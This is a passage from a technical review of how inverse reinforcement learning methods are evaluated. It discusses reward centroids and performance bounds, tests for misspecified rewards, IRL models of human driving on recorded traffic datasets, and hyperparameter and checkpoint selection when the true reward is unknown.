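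*Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) describes three ways to choose a single policy from a feasible set of rewards. An optimistic method plans with any feasible reward, which may not be the right one. A cautious method minimises the largest loss over the set, which can be too conservative and hard to compute. An averaging method, which seems a reasonable compromise, minimises the average loss. Lazzati and Metelli prove that the usual way of averaging, which gives equal weight to every reward between −1 and 1, can make some policies more likely than others before anyone sees a demonstration.

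They propose a different bounded set of rewards that gives every relevant policy equal weight. The average of the feasible rewards in this set is called the reward centroid. For an optimal, deterministic expert, it is 1 for the expert's action in each visited state and 0 for the other actions there. For a maximum-causal-entropy expert, it is $\log \pi_E(a \mid s)$, the logarithm of the probability that the expert takes action $a$ in state $s$.

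These centroids reward an agent for repeating the expert's actions. In the paper's simulations on 10-by-10 grids, policies still tried to replay those actions after the direction of every movement was reversed. In the three-state example, the estimated centroid is 1 for going right in B or C, 0 for going left there, and one half for either action in A, which the demonstrator never visited. Planning with this reward works in the original environment, but if the environment changes so that moving right in C leads to A, the agent keeps going right and earns a true return of 3.32 instead of 4.74. The centroid is a clear, reproducible default, but reporting it doesn't replace reporting the spread.

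### What a performance bound certifies

A bound on performance sounds like a substitute for the true reward, but its meaning depends on which reward measures the performance. For an optimal, deterministic expert, Lazzati and Metelli prove that the estimated centroid is exactly right with probability at least $1-\delta$ if the number of trajectories is at least

$$\frac{\log(|\mathcal{S}_E|/\delta)}{p_{\min}},$$

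where $|\mathcal{S}_E|$ is the number of states the expert can visit and $p_{\min}$ is the chance that a trajectory includes the rarest of them. Each trajectory must have at least as many steps as the environment has states. With 100 visited states, a rarest state that appears in 1% of trajectories and $\delta = 0.05$, about 760 trajectories are enough.

This certifies the estimate of the centroid, but the centroid itself may still be far from the expert's reward. They also prove that planning with the centroid gives an optimal policy in the original environment if the behavioural model is correct. For new environments, they bound the difference between the best values achievable under the estimated and exact centroids. That bound doesn't cover the expert's true return, and in the altered three-state example the agent loses 1.42 even though the centroid is exact.

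A bound over the whole feasible set is more useful. If $x$ can be anything from −1 to 1, a policy that always goes right from A loses at most 0.9 compared with the best plan, which happens when $x = 1$. The evaluator can guarantee this without knowing $x$, assuming that the demonstrator was optimal, the rewards in B and C are correct, and the environment hasn't changed. A posterior's 95% bound has similar conditions, because the 95% refers to rewards drawn from that posterior. If the true reward lies outside the family that the method considers, the bound doesn't cover it.

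### Which tests catch Reward 2

Reward 2 is wrong only in A, so each test catches it under some conditions and misses it under others.

| Test | Catches Reward 2 | Misses Reward 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out likelihood | The planner can enter A | The planner uses only B and C |
| New situation | People start in A | A wall blocks the way from B to A |
| Trajectory ranking | One trajectory stays in A | All trajectories stay in B and C |
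| Human judgement | Judges watch a new policy | Judges watch an in-loop policy that goes right |
| Inspection | Someone checks A and knows it has no value | Someone checks only the demonstrated steps |

Reward 2 would pass all five tests if an evaluator ran them under the conditions in the last column. Adding tests doesn't help if none of them involves A. Held-out likelihood with a full planner is usually the easiest way to include A, because it needs no new recordings. If an offline method has no model of what happens in A, the evaluator needs either a simulator for training a new policy or another demonstration that starts in A.

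The safest pair of checks for this example is held-out likelihood, computed with the full planner, and a ranking of all three plans from B. Reward 1 passes both checks and Reward 2 fails both. Reward 3 also fails the ranking, but if the demonstrator is optimal, likelihood can't distinguish it from the true reward once the noise level is fitted.

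## Evaluating models of human driving on recorded traffic

Driving is a popular application of IRL because people drive every day and cameras can record thousands of them. No one knows these drivers' true reward, so the evaluator needs tests that don't require it. The recordings also contain measurement errors, which can be mistaken for preferences. In addition, the other drivers in the recordings were reacting to the person whom the model replaces. Real drivers brake and make room, unlike the cars in the toy highway simulator, which ignore the agent.

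### What the datasets record

| Dataset | How it was recorded | Size | Main content |
|---|---|---|---|
| NGSIM, US 101 | Fixed cameras above a Los Angeles motorway | 45 minutes on a 640-metre stretch | Car following, lane changes and merging as congestion builds |
| highD | Drones above German motorways | 60 recordings at six sites, about 110,000 vehicles | Fast driving and lane changes, few merges |
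| pNEUMA | A group of drones above central Athens | About half a million trajectories | City streets, junctions and mixed traffic |
| Waymo Open Motion | Sensors on Waymo's cars in US cities | About 100,000 scenes of 20 seconds | Junctions, merges, pedestrians and cyclists |
| nuPlan | Sensors on cars driven by people in four cities | Over 1,200 hours | Turns, lane changes, pick-ups and other city driving |

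A camera above the road records every vehicle, but only briefly, for an average of 14 seconds in highD. A car's own sensors can record a scene for longer but miss vehicles hidden behind a lorry. Either recording may leave out the reason for a manoeuvre, such as an exit two kilometres ahead, and an IRL method will then attribute the manoeuvre to something in the data instead.

In *A human factors approach to validating driver models for interaction-aware automated vehicles*, Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2021) recommend recordings made without the drivers' knowledge, because people may drive differently when they know that researchers are watching. They chose highD, which was recorded by drones, over NGSIM, which was recorded by fixed cameras, because drones measure positions more precisely. They rejected pNEUMA because their model was meant for motorways.

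The evaluator also has to choose which manoeuvres to include. Siebinga and colleagues used only lane changes to the left. German drivers must return to the right-hand lane when it is free, and the reward they were testing had no term for that rule.

### How measurement error becomes a preference

Most driving rewards include acceleration and jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, because passengers dislike both. Cameras record positions, so researchers have to calculate acceleration from differences between frames, which magnifies small errors. If the positions have independent errors with standard deviation $\sigma$ and the frames are $\Delta t$ apart, the simplest calculation gives errors of

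$$\sigma_{\text{acceleration}} = \frac{\sqrt{6}\,\sigma}{\Delta t^2}, \qquad \sigma_{\text{jerk}} = \frac{\sqrt{20}\,\sigma}{\Delta t^3}.$$

The next table shows the results for a position error of one centimetre.

| Standard deviation of the error | 10 frames per second (NGSIM) | 25 frames per second (highD) |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | 0.14 m/s | 0.35 m/s |
| Acceleration | 2.4 m/s² | 15 m/s² |
| Jerk | 45 m/s³ | 700 m/s³ |

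Comfortable braking is about 3 m/s², so at 10 frames per second a one-centimetre position error is nearly enough to hide it. Without smoothing, a higher frame rate makes the problem worse. Real errors are usually similar in neighbouring frames, which reduces the effect, but even processed data can contain accelerations that no ordinary car could reach. Siebinga and colleagues report a maximum forward acceleration of 20 m/s² in highD, about twice the acceleration of gravity.

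These errors don't average out in a reward that uses absolute values or squares. With the 2.4 m/s² error above, a car travelling at a steady speed has an average measured absolute acceleration of almost 2 m/s². If a maximum entropy method compares this recording with smooth candidate trajectories, the driver appears to accept more acceleration and jerk than any candidate contains. The method therefore keeps raising the weights on both, and may produce a reward that favours jerky driving.

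Huang, Wu and Lv (2020), in *Driving Behavior Modeling using Naturalistic Human Driving Data with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, had this problem with NGSIM. They smoothed the positions by fitting a cubic curve within a moving two-second window, but the human trajectories were still much less smooth than the candidate trajectories, so they replaced each human trajectory with a polynomial like those used for the candidates.

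This makes the comparison fair but removes some of the behaviour. Huang and colleagues define the forward part of each polynomial by the starting position, speed and acceleration and the final speed and acceleration. If a driver briefly brakes and then returns to the original speed, the polynomial can omit the braking. The learned weight on jerk then depends more on which manoeuvres the driver chose than on how smoothly they carried them out. An evaluator can check how much the processing matters by fitting the reward again with a shorter and a longer smoothing window. If the weight on comfort changes sign or the ranking of drivers changes, the weights are not reliable evidence of preferences.

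### The NGSIM evaluation step by step

Huang and colleagues compared a separate reward for each driver with one general reward for everyone. They tested 100 drivers, half of whom changed lanes.

Each driver crossed the recorded stretch in about 50 to 70 seconds. Huang and colleagues took 50 five-second segments from each crossing, then randomly chose 35 for training and 15 for testing.

For each segment, the program generates candidate trajectories from the driver's starting state. The target speed varies from 5 m/s below the current speed to 5 m/s above it, in steps of 1 m/s, and the car can stay in its lane or move one lane to either side. This gives at most 33 candidates.

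**Simulating the consequences.** A simulated car follows each candidate among the recorded traffic. A nearby vehicle keeps to its recorded path unless the simulated car leaves it too small a gap ahead. That vehicle then follows the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a standard formula that sets acceleration from speed and the distance to the vehicle ahead.

The reward used to score the candidates is a weighted sum of eight features: speed, forward and sideways acceleration, forward jerk, closeness to the vehicles in front and behind, collisions, and the braking that the manoeuvre forces on others. Huang and colleagues fixed the collision weight at −10 because this worked better than learning it.

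**Fitting the weights.** With $f_i$ for the feature totals of candidate $i$ and $\theta$ for the weights, the driver chooses that candidate with probability

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{\theta^\top f_i}}{\sum_j e^{\theta^\top f_j}}.$$

The program adjusts $\theta$ to make the human trajectories as likely as possible, with a small penalty on large weights. Apart from the penalty's effect, each adjustment is proportional to the human's feature totals minus the probability-weighted average of the candidates' totals.

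"Human likeness" is the smallest distance between where any of the three most probable candidates ends and where the person was after five seconds. Despite its name, it is an error, so lower values are better.

| Model | Average error | Trajectories allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Personal reward | 2.07 m | 3 |
| General reward | 2.68 m | 3 |
| IDM with a lane-change rule | 4.50 m | 1 |
| Constant speed | 4.99 m | 1 |

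The comparison with the last two models is unfair because the learned rewards are scored on the best of three attempts, while those models get only one. In Huang and colleagues' set-up, changing the target speed by 1 m/s moves the endpoint by 2.5 metres. Suppose a model's three attempts are at neighbouring speeds in the correct lane, and the person is equally likely to end anywhere in the 7.5 metres that the attempts cover. With the same reward, the average error is about 0.6 metres for the best of the three and 1.9 metres for the middle one alone. A fair test would give every model one attempt, or give the baselines three, for instance by adding a slightly faster and a slightly slower version of each.

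The gap between personal and general rewards is also hard to interpret. Fifty segments of five seconds each have to overlap if they come from a 60-second crossing. If they are evenly spaced, each shares almost four seconds with the next, and about nine in ten test segments have an immediate neighbour in the training set. A personal reward is therefore tested mostly on moments that were in its training data. The general reward was learned from 150 segments by 20 drivers, so it used no data from at least 80 of the 100 test drivers. Some of the 0.6-metre advantage may reflect individual driving styles, but the overlap could also account for some of it. Testing on the last part of each crossing, with a five-second gap after the training data, would help separate the two effects.

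The experiment tests prediction, because the reward scores only the candidates that Huang and colleagues generate. They acknowledge this and leave open whether the reward would work in ordinary reinforcement learning.

### How the candidate set limits the score

The predicted trajectory must be one of the candidates, so even the true reward would give some error. If the candidates' endpoints are 2.5 metres apart, a driver who stays in the lane and within the candidates' range of speeds can end as far as 1.25 metres from the nearest endpoint. Outside that range, the error can be much larger. A driver who brakes at 2 m/s² for five seconds ends 25 metres short of where they would have been at constant speed. The slowest candidate ends only 12.5 metres short, so no set of weights can bring the error for that driver below 12.5 metres.

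More candidates reduce this error but take longer to simulate. The planner that Rosbach and colleagues tuned generated about 4,000 per cycle, over 100 times as many. Errors from papers that use different candidate sets therefore aren't directly comparable, even on the same recordings.

*Learning from Naturalistic Driving Data for Human-like Autonomous Highway Driving* by Xu, Ding and colleagues (2020) shows how to separate the two sources of error. The researchers recorded their own data on Beijing's 4th Ring Road and measured the distance from each human trajectory to the closest candidate, to the candidate chosen using the learned reward, and to every candidate. The first distance is the best attainable score, and the last shows how well random choice would do. Selection using the learned reward did much better than random choice but often did not select the closest candidate.

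A score is easier to judge when the errors of random choice, the closest candidate and the chosen candidate are all reported. If random choice has an average error of 8 metres, the closest candidate 0.6 metres and the chosen candidate 2.1 metres, choosing by the reward gives about 80% of the possible improvement over random choice. If random choice had an error of only 3 metres and the other two errors were unchanged, that figure would be about 38%.

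Xu and colleagues also tested whether the reward predicted the driver's choice of lane. With terms only for comfort, speed and safety, it did so correctly in 70% of 143 test cases. Adding a term from a classifier trained to predict lane changes raised this to 86%, although the classifier alone correctly predicted whether the driver would change lanes only 77% of the time. The added term is the negative logarithm of the classifier's predicted probability, so that part of the reward is behavioural cloning. It doesn't explain why the driver changed lanes and may not predict well if traffic rules change.

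The accuracy of lane choices depends heavily on how common lane changes are in the test data. When Xu and colleagues used data with many more car-following examples, the simple reward's accuracy rose from 70% to 90%, but it recognised only 60% of lane changes. Always predicting that the driver stays in the lane would have scored 82%. Evaluators should report accuracy separately for each manoeuvre.

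### A smaller study of merging

*Probabilistic Prediction of Interactive Driving Behavior via Hierarchical Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Zhan and Tomizuka, 2018) fits rewards without a fixed candidate set. It uses 134 merges from the part of NGSIM recorded on Interstate 80 near San Francisco, 80 for training and 54 for testing. In its model, the merging driver first chooses whether to go in front of or behind a car already in the lane, then chooses an exact path. The other driver similarly decides whether to yield or pass. The model has separate weights for each choice.

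The method fits the weights for the path by assuming that each recorded path is close to the best one nearby and approximating the reward around the recorded path with a quadratic function. This gives a formula for the probability of the recorded path without listing the alternatives. The approximation can fail if the driver was far from any good path or if an equally good path lies elsewhere.

To test how well the models predicted the choice between manoeuvres, Sun and colleagues took 2,000 short test cases from the 54 merges. Each case had four possible motion patterns, one of which actually happened. They compared the IRL model with a neural network and a hidden Markov model, which infers a driver's unobserved intention from their movements. Lower scores are better in the next table.

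| Error | Hidden Markov model | Neural network | IRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too little probability on the real pattern | 0.070 | 0.056 | 0.112 |
| False alarms about aggressive driving | 0.048 | 0.049 | 0.018 |
| Missed dangers | 0.136 | 0.130 | 0.070 |
| Published total | 0.255 | 0.236 | 0.205 |

IRL has the best total but is the worst at predicting what actually happened, because the total also counts the two kinds of error that matter for safety, with weights that the evaluator chooses. That weighting may be right for a car that has to avoid accidents, but the best total isn't evidence that IRL describes drivers more accurately. The 2,000 cases come from only 54 merges, so they are not all independent tests.

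The predicted paths had an average error of 0.62 metres, which isn't directly comparable with Huang and colleagues' 2.07 metres. Sun and colleagues averaged the error over a three-second path, while Huang and colleagues measured only the endpoint after five seconds. A constant acceleration error of 0.4 m/s² would produce an error of 0.6 metres by the first measure and 5 metres by the second. The 0.62-metre figure also comes from only 20 test trajectories, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.5 to 0.7 metres if they are independent. The model is also designed to receive the other car's future path. That makes sense when the other car is an autonomous vehicle with a planned path, but a predictor of ordinary traffic wouldn't have this information.

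### What average error misses on highD

A model's predictions can have a small average error and still include a crash. Lanes on the NGSIM motorway are 3.66 metres wide, so two cars 1.8 metres wide, driving in the centres of adjacent lanes, have less than 2 metres between them. A prediction that is wrong by 2 metres may put a car slightly farther along an empty lane or into the side of its neighbour, and the displacement error is the same in both cases.

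For this reason, Siebinga and colleagues check which manoeuvre a model makes before they measure how the model carries it out. They tested a driver model that Sadigh and colleagues had used in a controller for autonomous cars. The model's reward has four features: keeping a preferred speed, staying near the centre of a lane, staying on the road, and keeping away from other vehicles. The last feature is a bell-shaped penalty around each vehicle. Its shape is fixed, and IRL learns only its weight.

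Siebinga and colleagues found 5,581 single lane changes to the left in highD and fitted a separate reward to each. The fitting failed for 2,302 of them, usually because the algorithm tried to reward the driver for departing from the preferred speed. They placed each of the other 3,279 agents in the situation it had learned from and gave it perfect knowledge of the surrounding vehicles' movements. Every human had changed lanes safely, but the agents did the following:

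| Outcome | Agents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Changed lanes | 1,318 | 40.2% |
| Hit another vehicle | 875 | 26.7% |
| Stayed in the lane | 593 | 18.1% |
| Left the road | 493 | 15.0% |

If the failed fits count as failures, the model reproduced only 24% of the original lane changes. The test also can't measure how often the model changes lanes when a person wouldn't, because it contains no such cases.

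Siebinga and colleagues measured how much room the agents left when they did change lanes. The time gap, which is the time the car needs to reach the current position of the vehicle ahead, averaged 1.05 seconds for people and 0.85 seconds for the agents at the moment of the lane change. Time to collision is how long the two vehicles would take to collide if neither changed speed. Its inverse averaged 0.19 per second for people and 0.47 for the agents, which corresponds to about 5 and 2 seconds. On average, the agents therefore changed lanes later and closer to the vehicle ahead, but the standardised differences were fairly small (0.23 and 0.30), so many individual lane changes were similar.

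Siebinga and colleagues traced many of the collisions to the shape of the penalty around other vehicles. A person changing lanes in dense traffic often enters the penalised area beside another car, and the method can fit this behaviour only by giving the penalty a low weight. An agent with that weight still gains nothing by entering the area, so it stays in its lane, but the penalty is too weak to stop it from eventually running into the vehicle ahead. Fitting real data made the model more dangerous because the reward could not represent what the driver was doing, and more demonstrations would not fix this. Siebinga and colleagues suggest replacing distance with time to collision.

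The planning horizon may be just as important. The agents planned five frames ahead, or 0.2 seconds, in which a car at the average speed of 30 m/s travels 6 metres. A driver who moves left to pass a lorry looks much farther ahead. Siebinga and colleagues did not test longer horizons, so their results are evidence against this combination of reward and planner, not against IRL in general.

### Open-loop and closed-loop results

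In an open-loop test, the evaluator compares the model's predictions with a fixed recording, and a mistake in one prediction doesn't affect the next. In a closed-loop test, the model drives, and its actions change the situations it faces later. Suppose a driver at 20 m/s brakes at 3 m/s² to stop behind a queue 67 metres away. A model that always predicts "keep the current speed" is wrong by 1.5 centimetres at each tenth of a second in an open-loop test. In a closed-loop test, it hits the queue after 3.3 seconds.

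Predictions over several seconds reveal some of these mistakes, but each prediction still starts from the person's real situation. The simpler three-state example has the same problem, since a policy can agree with the demonstrator on 95% of the recorded steps and still earn no reward.

In *Modeling Human Driving Behavior through Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Bhattacharyya, Wulfe and colleagues (2020) compared GAIL with behavioural cloning in closed-loop tests on NGSIM. They replaced a recorded driver with a learned one that controlled acceleration and steering. They then measured its distance from the recorded driver's path and its time off the road, and counted collisions and instances of hard braking.

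Cloned drivers stayed close to the human's path over short periods, but their errors accumulated, and they left the road more often than GAIL drivers did. A test lasting only a second or two would have missed most of this difference. The best GAIL driver, which had a memory of earlier observations, matched the human data more closely than the clones did on every measure except hard braking, which it did too rarely.

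None of these measures is enough on its own. One baseline ignored the road and drew its actions from a fixed distribution, so it never braked hard but often crashed. In a separate experiment with simulated driving styles, a model trained without a simulator kept almost the right speed for each style but ran off the road. The goal is also to match the human rate of each event, not to reduce it to zero, since people sometimes brake hard.

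### Replayed traffic that does not react

In most closed-loop tests on recordings, the model controls one car and the others repeat their recorded movements. This can make a good model look bad. If the model moves into a gap one second before the human driver did, the replayed car behind drives into it, although a real driver would have slowed down. Bhattacharyya and colleagues found that a rule-based driver that should never collide had about the same collision rate as their best GAIL driver. They suggest this may be because the replayed cars could not fully react to the car under test.

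A rule-based driver is therefore a useful control, because it shows roughly how many collisions come from the test itself. The evaluator should also count collisions in which the model hits the vehicle ahead separately from those in which a replayed vehicle hits the model from behind. In many of the highD study's collisions, the model hit the vehicle ahead, which is hard to attribute to replay.

Replay can also help a model, because if the recorded cars slow down to let the person merge, their movements reveal the merge before it happens. Huang and colleagues measured this effect by replacing the surrounding cars' recorded futures with forecasts. They also tried removing the cars' reactions, and removing the feature that counts the braking forced on others. All errors are in metres.

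| Version | Personal reward, training | Personal reward, test | General reward, test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 1.57 | 2.07 | 2.68 |
| Forecasts instead of recorded futures during testing | – | 2.32 | 2.72 |
| Other cars never react | 1.53 | 2.15 | 3.17 |
| No feature for braking forced on others | 1.71 | 2.20 | 3.41 |

With forecasts, the advantage of the personal rewards fell from 0.61 to 0.41 metres, so a third of it depended on information a real car would not have. When the other cars never reacted, the fit to the training data improved but the test results got worse. Huang and colleagues suggest that some reasonable manoeuvres then end in simulated crashes, so the method wrongly treats them as ones the driver would never consider. Replay can therefore distort the recovered reward as well as its score.

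Letting the model control every car avoids replaying recorded traffic, but it is a harder test. When Bhattacharyya and colleagues used a GAIL policy trained on one car to control many, its errors grew quickly with the number of cars because each car's mistakes disturbed its neighbours. Errors grew much more slowly for a policy trained with many cars at once. This test is necessary for models meant for traffic simulation, but may not be for those meant to predict a single driver.

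### Comparing distributions of behaviour

Drivers in the same situation act differently, and displacement error penalises a model for reproducing that variety. Suppose 30% of drivers merge in front of another car and 70% behind it. A model that always merges behind matches the recording 70% of the time, while a model that merges in front 30% of the time, as people do, matches it only 58% of the time. The second model is better for simulating traffic because the first never produces a driver who merges in front.

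Held-out likelihood would favour the second model, but it requires the probability of each recorded action or path, which many simulators can't calculate. Distributional realism is a substitute that compares the simulated and recorded distributions of measurable quantities, such as speed or distance to the nearest vehicle.

The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge, which began in 2023, scores models this way on the Waymo Open Motion data. A model is given about one second of a scene and simulates the next eight seconds for all road users, 32 times. For each quantity, the scoring program makes a histogram from the 32 simulations and looks up the probability of what actually happened. It combines the results for movement, interactions (including collisions) and position on the road into one score. The model controls every road user, so simulated cars can't be hit by replayed cars that don't react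 to them.

The score is a poor measure of how well a model reproduces rare events, which matter most for safety. If a model produces a manoeuvre 1% of the time, the manoeuvre will be missing from all 32 simulations in 72% of scenes. The score also evaluates each quantity separately, so a model with realistic speeds and distances could score well even if it combines them badly, for example by driving fast when it is close to another car.

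Realistic behaviour doesn't require a recovered reward either. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (2025) reports that drivers that learned by practising against copies of themselves behaved realistically when compared with human driving. The researchers designed the reward themselves and used no human driving data for training. A realism score therefore can't show that a method inferred what people want.

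### Rewards learned from something other than drivers

Before interpreting a driving score, an evaluator should check what information went into the reward. Bhattacharyya and colleagues added penalties to the GAIL reward for colliding, leaving the road and braking hard. The new policy did all three less often and also stayed closer to the human paths. The drop in collisions shows that the penalties worked, but the policy learned to avoid collisions partly from a rule the researchers wrote. The closer match to human paths is better evidence of imitation because no penalty measured it directly.

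*IRL-VLA* (2025) goes further in this direction. It trains a network to predict the scores that a driving benchmark gives to planned trajectories. The network then provides the reward for training a policy that turns camera images into a driving plan. Experts designed the scores, which cover things like collisions, progress and comfort. The network imitates the scoring program so that training doesn't have to run the slower simulation each time. Despite its name, the method doesn't infer the reward from the choices of human drivers.

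A high benchmark score for such a policy shows that the network is a good enough copy of the scoring program to train on. This can be useful, but it does not test whether a method can recover a driver's preferences. Such a policy is also easier to evaluate, because the scoring program is a known true reward that evaluators can use to check whether the policy is exploiting the network's errors. They cannot run this check on a reward inferred from the drivers in NGSIM or highD.

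## Tuning, seeds and implementation details in comparisons between algorithms

Two researchers can run the same IRL algorithm on the same task and reach opposite conclusions about it. The algorithm's score depends on how well they choose its hyperparameters, which are settings fixed before training, such as the learning rate or the size of a network. It also depends on luck, the amount of training and the reinforcement learner inside the algorithm. A published ranking, for example of adversarial methods against behavioural cloning, reflects all of these as well as the differences between the algorithms themselves.

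### Tuning on a reward that the user doesn't have

Researchers usually tune an algorithm by training it with many settings and keeping the setting that gives the highest true return. Someone who needs IRL can't do this because they don't have the true reward. If they did, they could train an agent on it directly.

Choosing settings by true return can reverse a ranking. Suppose method X scores 1.0 with one setting in ten and 0.2 with the others, while method Y scores 0.7 with any setting. If researchers try $k$ random settings and keep the best by true return, X's expected score is $1 - 0.8 \times 0.9^k$. This is 0.69 for nine settings, 0.72 for ten and 0.94 for 25, so X has the higher expected score if the researchers try at least ten. A user who can't tell good settings from bad ones would get 0.28 from X on average, and should choose Y.

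Hussenot, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2021), in *Hyperparameter Selection for Imitation Learning*, asked how well people can tune without the true reward. They argue that researchers should choose settings using only what the intended user would have. They tested four substitutes for the true return:

| Measure | What it compares | New episodes needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action error | The learner's and expert's actions in the recorded states | No | Worse than state divergence |
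| State divergence | The states that the learner and the expert visit | Yes | Best for every algorithm |
| Random network distillation | How unfamiliar the learner's states are | Yes | Good for walking robots, poor for the Adroit hand |
| Imitation return | The learner's total recovered reward | Yes | Usually worse than action error |

State divergence here is the Wasserstein distance, roughly the average distance the learner's states would have to move to match the expert's. Random network distillation trains one network on the demonstrations to copy the outputs of a second network with random weights. The copy is inaccurate in states unlike those in the demonstrations, so a large error means that the learner has reached such a state.

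The study covered behavioural cloning, a GAIL-style adversarial method, and PWIL, which rewards the learner for staying close to the expert's states and actions. It used five walking and running tasks and four Adroit hand tasks, with demonstrations from trained agents. For each algorithm and task, Hussenot and colleagues trained 500 agents, using 100 random settings for each of five seeds. A seed fixes the random numbers in a run, including the starting weights of the networks. To simulate a user who could try only 25 settings, they drew 25 of the 100, picked one by each measure, and looked up its true return. They repeated this 20 times per seed.

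Hussenot and colleagues used state divergence to choose both the algorithm and its settings, and the chosen policies performed about as well as the demonstrator in both groups of tasks. Action error worked poorly for choosing between algorithms because it favoured behavioural cloning, which minimises the same error during training. Withholding demonstrations for the evaluation made little difference, so a user with few demonstrations may do better to train on all of them.

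On the hand tasks, all three algorithms did much better when their settings were chosen using the true return than when they were chosen using any substitute. Part of this gap may come from policies that beat the expert, which a measure of similarity to the expert would not favour. Hussenot and colleagues regard these policies as an artefact of selection, since every algorithm was meant to copy the expert.

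The imitation return is unreliable for choosing between IRL settings, even though the recovered reward might seem the natural measure to use. Each run has its own reward, on its own scale, so the returns are not comparable. In the three-state example, an optimal agent gets a return of 4 under Reward 1 and 13.5 under Reward 2. A user who recovered these rewards from two settings and compared the returns would pick Reward 2, although its agent goes to the wrong end. A user who compared state divergence on newly trained policies would pick Reward 1.

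That condition matters because Hussenot and colleagues scored only in-loop policies. In the HalfCheetah experiments by McKinney and colleagues, the settings with the best in-loop policies gave the worst rewards for retraining. A user who wants the reward should therefore retrain a policy on the reward from each promising setting and compute that policy's state divergence.

The Wasserstein distance did less well in *A Comparison of Imitation Learning Algorithms for Bimanual Manipulation* (Drolet, Stepputtis and colleagues, 2024), which measured it between the expert's state-action pairs and those of the best policy from each of six algorithms. The study found no clear relation between this distance and performance, and the three algorithms with the highest returns were the farthest from the expert. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the results of Hussenot and colleagues, who had to separate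 good policies from useless ones, whereas Drolet and colleagues compared only the best policy from each algorithm. State divergence may be good enough to reject bad settings but not to rank good ones. It also requires a sensible distance between states, which is easy to define for joint angles and hard for camera images.

Hyperparameters can also be tuned on other tasks where the true reward is known. In the experiments by Hussenot and colleagues, this worked better with more tasks, but tuning by state divergence on the target task still gave better results. Hyperparameters for behavioral cloning transferred better than those for the other two algorithms. They transferred well from the hand tasks to the walking tasks, but not from the walking tasks to the hand tasks.

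### Choosing a checkpoint without the true reward

The same problem comes up within a single run, which produces many saved policies to choose from. Hussenot and colleagues found that stopping early almost always helped when they used state divergence to choose the stopping point and the task was not already nearly solved. The gains were largest for PWIL on the hand tasks.

*Expert Proximity as Surrogate Rewards for Single Demonstration Imitation Learning* (Chiang, Lan and colleagues, 2024) presents TDIL, a method that learns from one demonstration and rewards the agent for getting within one step of a demonstrated state. A classifier judges which states are within one step, so the reward changes as the classifier improves. On Hopper, Ant and Walker2d, the agent's total learned reward rose and then fell during training, while the true return followed a different pattern. Dividing this total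 by the demonstration's total under the current reward removed most of the drift, and the ratio tracked the true return on all five robots.

The ratio suits TDIL because TDIL's reward is never negative. For a general IRL reward, the ratio depends on where the reward's zero is set. Subtracting 0.4 from every step of Reward 1 doesn't change how policies rank, but it makes the demonstrator's total zero, which leaves the ratio undefined. The ratio doesn't protect against errors in the reward either. An agent that optimises Reward 2 has a ratio of 1.5, while one that optimises Reward 1 has a ratio of 1. In their main comparison with other methods, Chiang and colleagues still picked every checkpoint by its true return.

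On a real robot, even running each checkpoint may be impractical. In *RACE*, Kim, Nah and Lee (2026) rank the checkpoints of a manipulation policy using only recorded successful episodes. At each recorded step, they compare the policy's action with the recorded one. If the difference is no larger than the differences between recorded actions in similar states, they treat it as harmless and give the step a score of 1. Otherwise the score is lower. They multiply the scores from the start of the episode up to each step, then average these products over the episode.

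Multiplying the step scores makes early mistakes count for more. If one action in a 20-step episode differs by twice the allowed amount and the rest are fine, that step scores $e^{-1}$, or 0.37. The episode scores 0.37 if the mistake is on the first step and 0.97 if it is on the last. Action agreement weights all steps equally, even when the first is crucial.

Kim and colleagues used eight simulated tasks with ten training seeds each. They ranked 12 checkpoints from each run and correlated the ranking with the true success rates.

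| Measure on withheld demonstrations | Rank correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| RACE | 0.83 | 0.72 to 0.92 |
| Distance from expert-like actions | 0.60 | 0.22 to 0.87 |
| Training loss on new data | 0.52 | 0.01 to 0.93 |
| Squared action error | −0.22 | −0.62 to 0.20 |

Squared action error was no better than guessing. RACE ranked the best checkpoint first in only 44% of runs but in the top five in 95%, so it is more useful for making a shortlist than for the final choice. These policies did not come from IRL. An evaluator could apply the measure to a policy trained on a recovered reward, but this would test the policy's actions, not the reward.

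### Settings that change the ranking

A large study by Orsini and colleagues shows that an adversarial method's score can depend heavily on choices that papers often leave out. One is observation normalisation, which rescales each input number to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. In their experiments, it often affected performance much more than the reward formula or the reinforcement learner did, helping on some tasks and hurting on others. The program can compute the means and standard deviations once from the demonstrations or keep updating them from the learner's experience, and the better option also varied by task. If only one method in a comparison normalises its inputs, the difference in scores may be due entirely to normalisation.

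Some settings matter only in combination. Orsini and colleagues compared several ways of regularising the discriminator, and spectral normalisation, which limits how sharply the network's output can change, was the best overall. Without a regulariser, the result depended heavily on the discriminator's learning rate. The best rate was $10^{-6}$, while the best rates for the reinforcement learner were 100 to 300 times higher, between $10^{-4}$ and $3 \times 10^{-4}$. A discriminator that learns this slowly probably can't memorise the demonstrations, so the low rate acts as a regulariser. Most of the regularisers that change the network itself worked about equally well over a range of rates.

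A researcher who gave both networks the same learning rate would conclude that the discriminator needs a regulariser. Orsini and colleagues describe an earlier study that compared regularisers using a single set of hyperparameters and concluded that one of them, the gradient penalty, was necessary with off-policy learners. Orsini and colleagues needed no regulariser on the four robots that the two studies shared.

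The $\log \pi(a \mid s)$ term in AIRL's discriminator, known as the "logit shift", significantly hurt performance, mainly because it worked badly with SAC. A likely cause is that the term assumes the steps come from the current policy, while SAC is off-policy and trains on stored steps from earlier versions of the policy. AIRL's shaping term made little difference.

Tuning for in-loop return would remove the logit shift, and the reward would then become constant when the learner matches the expert, as GAIL's does. Orsini and colleagues acknowledge that these parts of AIRL were meant for recovering transferable rewards. A paper that compares "AIRL" with other methods should therefore report whether it kept the logit shift and which learner it used.

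### A cheap test of sensitivity

Few researchers can train hundreds of thousands of agents. Drolet and colleagues ran a smaller test in which a simulated two-armed robot had to fit a part with four holes onto four pegs, with about 1 mm of clearance. They tuned each algorithm, then raised or lowered its numerical settings by 15% and averaged the results.

Trying every combination of settings would take too many runs, since ten settings with two levels each have 1,024 combinations. Drolet and colleagues instead used a covering array, a short list of runs that includes every combination of levels for any small group of settings. For ten two-level settings, six runs are enough to include all four combinations of levels for every pair of settings.

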